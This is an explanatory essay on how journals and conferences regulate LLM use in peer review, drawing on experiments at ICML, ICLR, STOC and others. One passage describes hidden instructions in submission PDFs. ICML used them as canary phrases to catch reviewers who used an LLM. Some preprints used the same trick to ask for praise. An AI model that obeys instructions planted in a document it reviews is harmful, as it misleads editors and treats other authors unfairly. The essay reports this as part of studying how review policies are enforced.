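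The upload bans protect authors' unpublished work, but they also prevent most verification, because a model can't check a regression without access to the manuscript. A referee at *The Accounting Review* may use a model to improve the sentence "the identification strategy is unconvincing" but not to test whether it is true. Lu and colleagues suggest that journals run these checks under their own confidentiality terms, or that authors run them before submitting.

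### Venues that run a check of their own

*Econometrica* comes closest to using AI only to verify papers, not to judge them. Its referees must read the paper and form their own view. After the editors conditionally accept it, they run an AI tool that looks for technical and expository problems but doesn't assess the contribution. By then people have already decided that the paper is worth publishing, so the tool can't influence their view of its importance. But referees may spend months on a paper before the tool finds a fatal error. The reproducibility stage that Choi and colleagues propose would save that time, but reviewers would see a list of faults before considering whether the paper matters.

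Kim, Deng and colleagues report that TMLR, a machine-learning journal, tested how well several AI reviewers assess soundness and is deploying one of them. STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered authors an optional check of mathematical rigour by a tool built on Google's Gemini. The results went only to the authors and the scheme's organisers, not to the programme committee.

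Lu and colleagues count AAAI-26 among the venues that separate the two tasks, because its AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations. But one of the stages that produced those reviews assessed significance, so the reviews still included the model's judgement of it. A chair who reads that a contribution is minor has little need for a score. EMNLP 2026, a conference on language processing, kept AI reviews further from the decision by showing them only to authors, after the authors had replied to the human reviewers.

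ICLR 2026 held reviewers responsible for their reviews rather than restricting which tasks they could give an LLM. Reviewers could use LLMs if they disclosed it, but false claims or invented references in a review broke the code of ethics and could lead the conference to reject the reviewer's own papers. The organisers also ran two AI detectors on every review and sent the results to area chairs. As Lu and colleagues summarise it, the rule doesn't stop a reviewer from asking a model whether a paper is important. Organisers can easily prove that a reference doesn't exist but would struggle to prove that a rating of significance was careless, so such a rule probably makes reviewers much more careful about checking facts than about judging significance.

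### The experiment at ICML 2026

ICML let authors choose between two policies. The conservative policy barred reviewers from using LLMs at all. The permissive one let them use an LLM to understand the paper and related work and to polish their reviews, but not to assess quality or significance, identify strengths and weaknesses, or suggest questions for the authors. Authors required the conservative policy for 29.4% of the 23,918 main-track papers. Only 16.2% of reviewers preferred that policy, while 33.9% preferred the permissive one and the rest were happy with either. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, similarly forbids reviewers to delegate "their judgment or critique" to an LLM.

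The permissive policy doesn't mention checking technical correctness, which is the task a model would be given if AI were used to verify papers but not to judge them. In a survey after reviewing ended, 40.7% of reviewers under that policy said they had used an LLM to check correctness. A reviewer could fairly claim that asking a model whether a lemma follows is part of trying to understand the paper, but copying the answer into the review delegates a criticism to the model.

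Kim, Deng and colleagues tested the policies with two randomised comparisons. In the first, they applied the ban to a random 10% of the papers whose authors had allowed LLM use.

| | Ban (1,686 papers) | Limited use (15,191 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1–6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1–5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

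In the second comparison, they randomly assigned a policy to reviewers who would accept either, and compared reviews of the 940 papers that had at least one such reviewer under each policy. Scores and confidence were again almost identical. Area chairs rated reviews slightly higher under limited use only in the first comparison, and adjusting for length removed about half of that difference.

These results don't show that LLM use leaves the quality of decisions unchanged. A conference with room for about a quarter of its submissions will accept about a quarter under any policy. If LLMs had led reviewers to reject 200 good papers and accept 200 bad ones instead, the acceptance rate would have stayed the same and the average score would hardly have changed.

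Many reviewers also broke their policy. In the survey, 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used an LLM anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one forbidden use. The true figures may be higher, because the survey excluded reviewers whom the conference had caught, and others may not have wanted to admit breaking the rules. Reviewers blamed heavy workloads and uncertainty about what was allowed.

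Such behaviour makes the effect of LLM use harder to see. If a policy affects scores only by changing how many reviewers use an LLM, then

$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{\text{effect of the policy}}{\text{share using an LLM if allowed} - \text{share using one if banned}}$$

In the second comparison, the policy changed scores by 0.002 points, with a 95% interval from −0.067 to 0.071. According to the survey, 91.5% of reviewers used an LLM under the permissive policy and 22.5% under the ban, a difference of 0.69. Dividing the interval by 0.69 gives a range for the effect of LLM use itself, which is only about a tenth of a point either way. But a program that detects AI-written text classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy, a difference of 0.13. Dividing by 0.13 instead widens the range to about half a point either way, enough to change many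 decisions. The program can't identify reviewers who used an LLM only to understand the paper, so 0.13 is probably too low. The experiment is good evidence that choosing between these two policies made little difference to average scores, but weaker evidence about the effect of LLM use.

The organisers enforced the ban by hiding instructions in each PDF that told any LLM to include two phrases, drawn at random from about 170,000, in its review. They identified 398 reviewers who were also authors and rejected 497 of their submissions. The method flagged only about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, far below the share of reviewers who admitted using an LLM, so it mostly caught careless reviewers. The editorial *"Give only a Positive Review". What does Peer Review still certify?* (2026) points out that at least seventeen preprints had used the same method in 2025, with hidden text asking for praise.

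ICML gave its area chairs no guidance on LLMs. Of the 160 who answered the survey, 75 had used one, and nearly half of those who described their use had asked it to combine the reviewers' views. Deciding which reviewer's objection should count for more is a judgement about the paper, so a conference that keeps LLMs out of reviewers' judgements may still let them influence the area chair's.

### STOC and authors who don't understand their papers

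STOC's new rules respond to a different problem, which the committee describes in *Explaining the New Policies*. AI tools have made it much easier for people to write papers that solve or make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone studies it. Such authors probably couldn't explain their result at the conference or answer questions about it. The committee also feared a flood of submissions. The two previous conferences received about 800 each, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules.

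For 2027, each person may be an author on at most five submissions. Submissions carry their authors' names and are public from the start. Authors must submit a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one of them appears and explains the work. Everyone may use LLMs if they disclose it. Reviewers may use them to validate proofs, check earlier work and understand technical points, but must evaluate the paper themselves. This is close to the position that AI should verify papers but not judge them. Making submissions public also avoids the confidentiality problem that led finance journals to ban uploads, but it means authors cannot keep a rejected paper private.

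Authors may use AI to prepare their slides, but an author has to give the talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call the video supplementary and don't require reviewers to watch it, but they allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone, "with no consideration of the technical merits".

The verify-not-judge position doesn't account for this requirement. Suppose a paper settles a famous open problem and Lean has accepted the proof, but its authors can't explain why the argument works. A STOC reviewer could still reject the paper, even though it is correct and significant. The committee gives two purposes for the conference, bringing researchers together to learn from each other and selecting the best papers, and the rejection makes more sense for the first than for the second. FOCS, another leading theory conference, is surveying researchers until 4 January on which of these goals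 should remain a priority in 2027 (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, *FOCS community survey*).

A recorded talk is also a weak test of understanding. An author can rehearse a script that an LLM wrote, and nobody can ask questions, even though the committee was worried about authors who can't answer them.

Despite a limit of five papers per author, STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as in either previous year and above the range the committee expected. Such a limit restrains only the most prolific authors, not newcomers who each submit one paper. ICLR has instead limited submissions from groups with no qualified reviewer among the authors. Last year it rejected a quarter of such papers without review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. But some of the papers from these groups were excellent, so the limit will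 probably keep out some good work.

### Hiring researchers when papers are cheap

Researchers write many papers partly because universities reward them for it. *How Will We Judge?*, a November 2026 post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, quotes hiring advice from a group of theory faculty. They recommend that departments consider any number of a candidate's works from before July 2026, but at most three from then onwards, which the candidate chooses. They also want departments to test more thoroughly how well candidates understand those works, for example in a "chalk talk" at a blackboard or a longer and more mathematical interview.

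Any recent paper beyond the third would then add nothing to an application, so the advice addresses the incentive that STOC's limit doesn't change. A chalk talk is also a better test than a video, because the audience can ask why a step is necessary or what happens if an assumption fails. But the advice increases the need to judge significance, because a department that can no longer count papers has to decide which candidate's three matter most, and people may not be very good at that.

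Fortnow also warns that if departments use statements about AI use to work out what candidates contributed, candidates will write them carefully, and perhaps misleadingly. The disclosures that STOC and ICLR require could have the same problem. Fortnow adds that letters of recommendation are less helpful than they were, because AI seems to have written many of them. Fortnow suggests that an AI interviewer could test how well candidates understand their own research, but expects departments to feel queasy about it. This would be another way to divide the work, with AI examining candidates and people judging their research.

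### Has any venue measured whether the division improves decisions?

No venue seems to have published such a measurement. The trials so far have mostly measured the reviews. At ICLR 2025, an LLM gave reviewers feedback on their drafts in a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews. According to Kim, Deng and colleagues, 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, which became longer and, in the judgment of blinded raters, more informative. NeurIPS 2026 randomly assigned volunteers to review without help, with an open-ended LLM assistant or with a structured one. That should be a cleaner test than ICML's of an assistant's effect, because the conference supplies the tool, but neither assistant separates checking claims from judging significance.

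King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. They also cite two comparisons with conflicting results. Human reviewers of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. But two editors of a cardiology journal, who didn't know which reviews came from AI, rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Even if AI reviews are better, we don't know whether editors who read them choose better papers.

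A trial of this division of work would need at least three groups of papers, assigned at random. The first would have only human reviewers, the second would add an AI report on correctness, and the third would also add an AI assessment of significance. Comparing the first two groups would show what the correctness report contributes. Comparing the second and third would test the view that AI should check papers but not judge their importance, by showing whether the AI's assessment of significance helps or does harm. Reviewers should record their views before seeing any AI report, so that the organisers can measure how the report changed them.

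The trial would also need a measure of success that doesn't come from the reviewers themselves. For correctness, independent experts could audit the accepted papers. Suppose that 10% of papers accepted without the check contain a serious error, and that the check would cut this to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group would need about

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.95)}{(0.10 - 0.05)^2} \approx 430$$

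accepted papers. At ICML's acceptance rate that means about 1,600 submissions per group, slightly fewer than the 1,686 that ICML switched to the ban. A large conference could therefore run the trial, but someone would have to audit about 860 papers for two groups, or 1,290 for all three.

Planting errors in papers would take less work. Kim, Deng and colleagues mention an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews caught an inserted flaw. But authors would have to agree to this, and an AI tool might find artificial errors more easily than real ones.

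Repeating the NeurIPS experiments with two committees would not be enough. If both committees received the same AI report, they would probably agree more often even when the report was wrong, so closer agreement would be a poor sign of success. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, compared panels of up to eight LLMs from different companies' model families with the human reviews of 1,404 conference submissions. A single LLM agreed with human reviewers about as well as another human did, but eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 people. The LLMs' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers, and none of six remedies both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

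Significance would take longest to measure. Specialists could rate each paper after five or ten years without knowing which group it had been in, but they would need to rate the rejected papers too. Otherwise, a group whose most original submissions were rejected might look no worse than the others. Researchers will at least be able to find the rejected papers at STOC, where every submission is now public.
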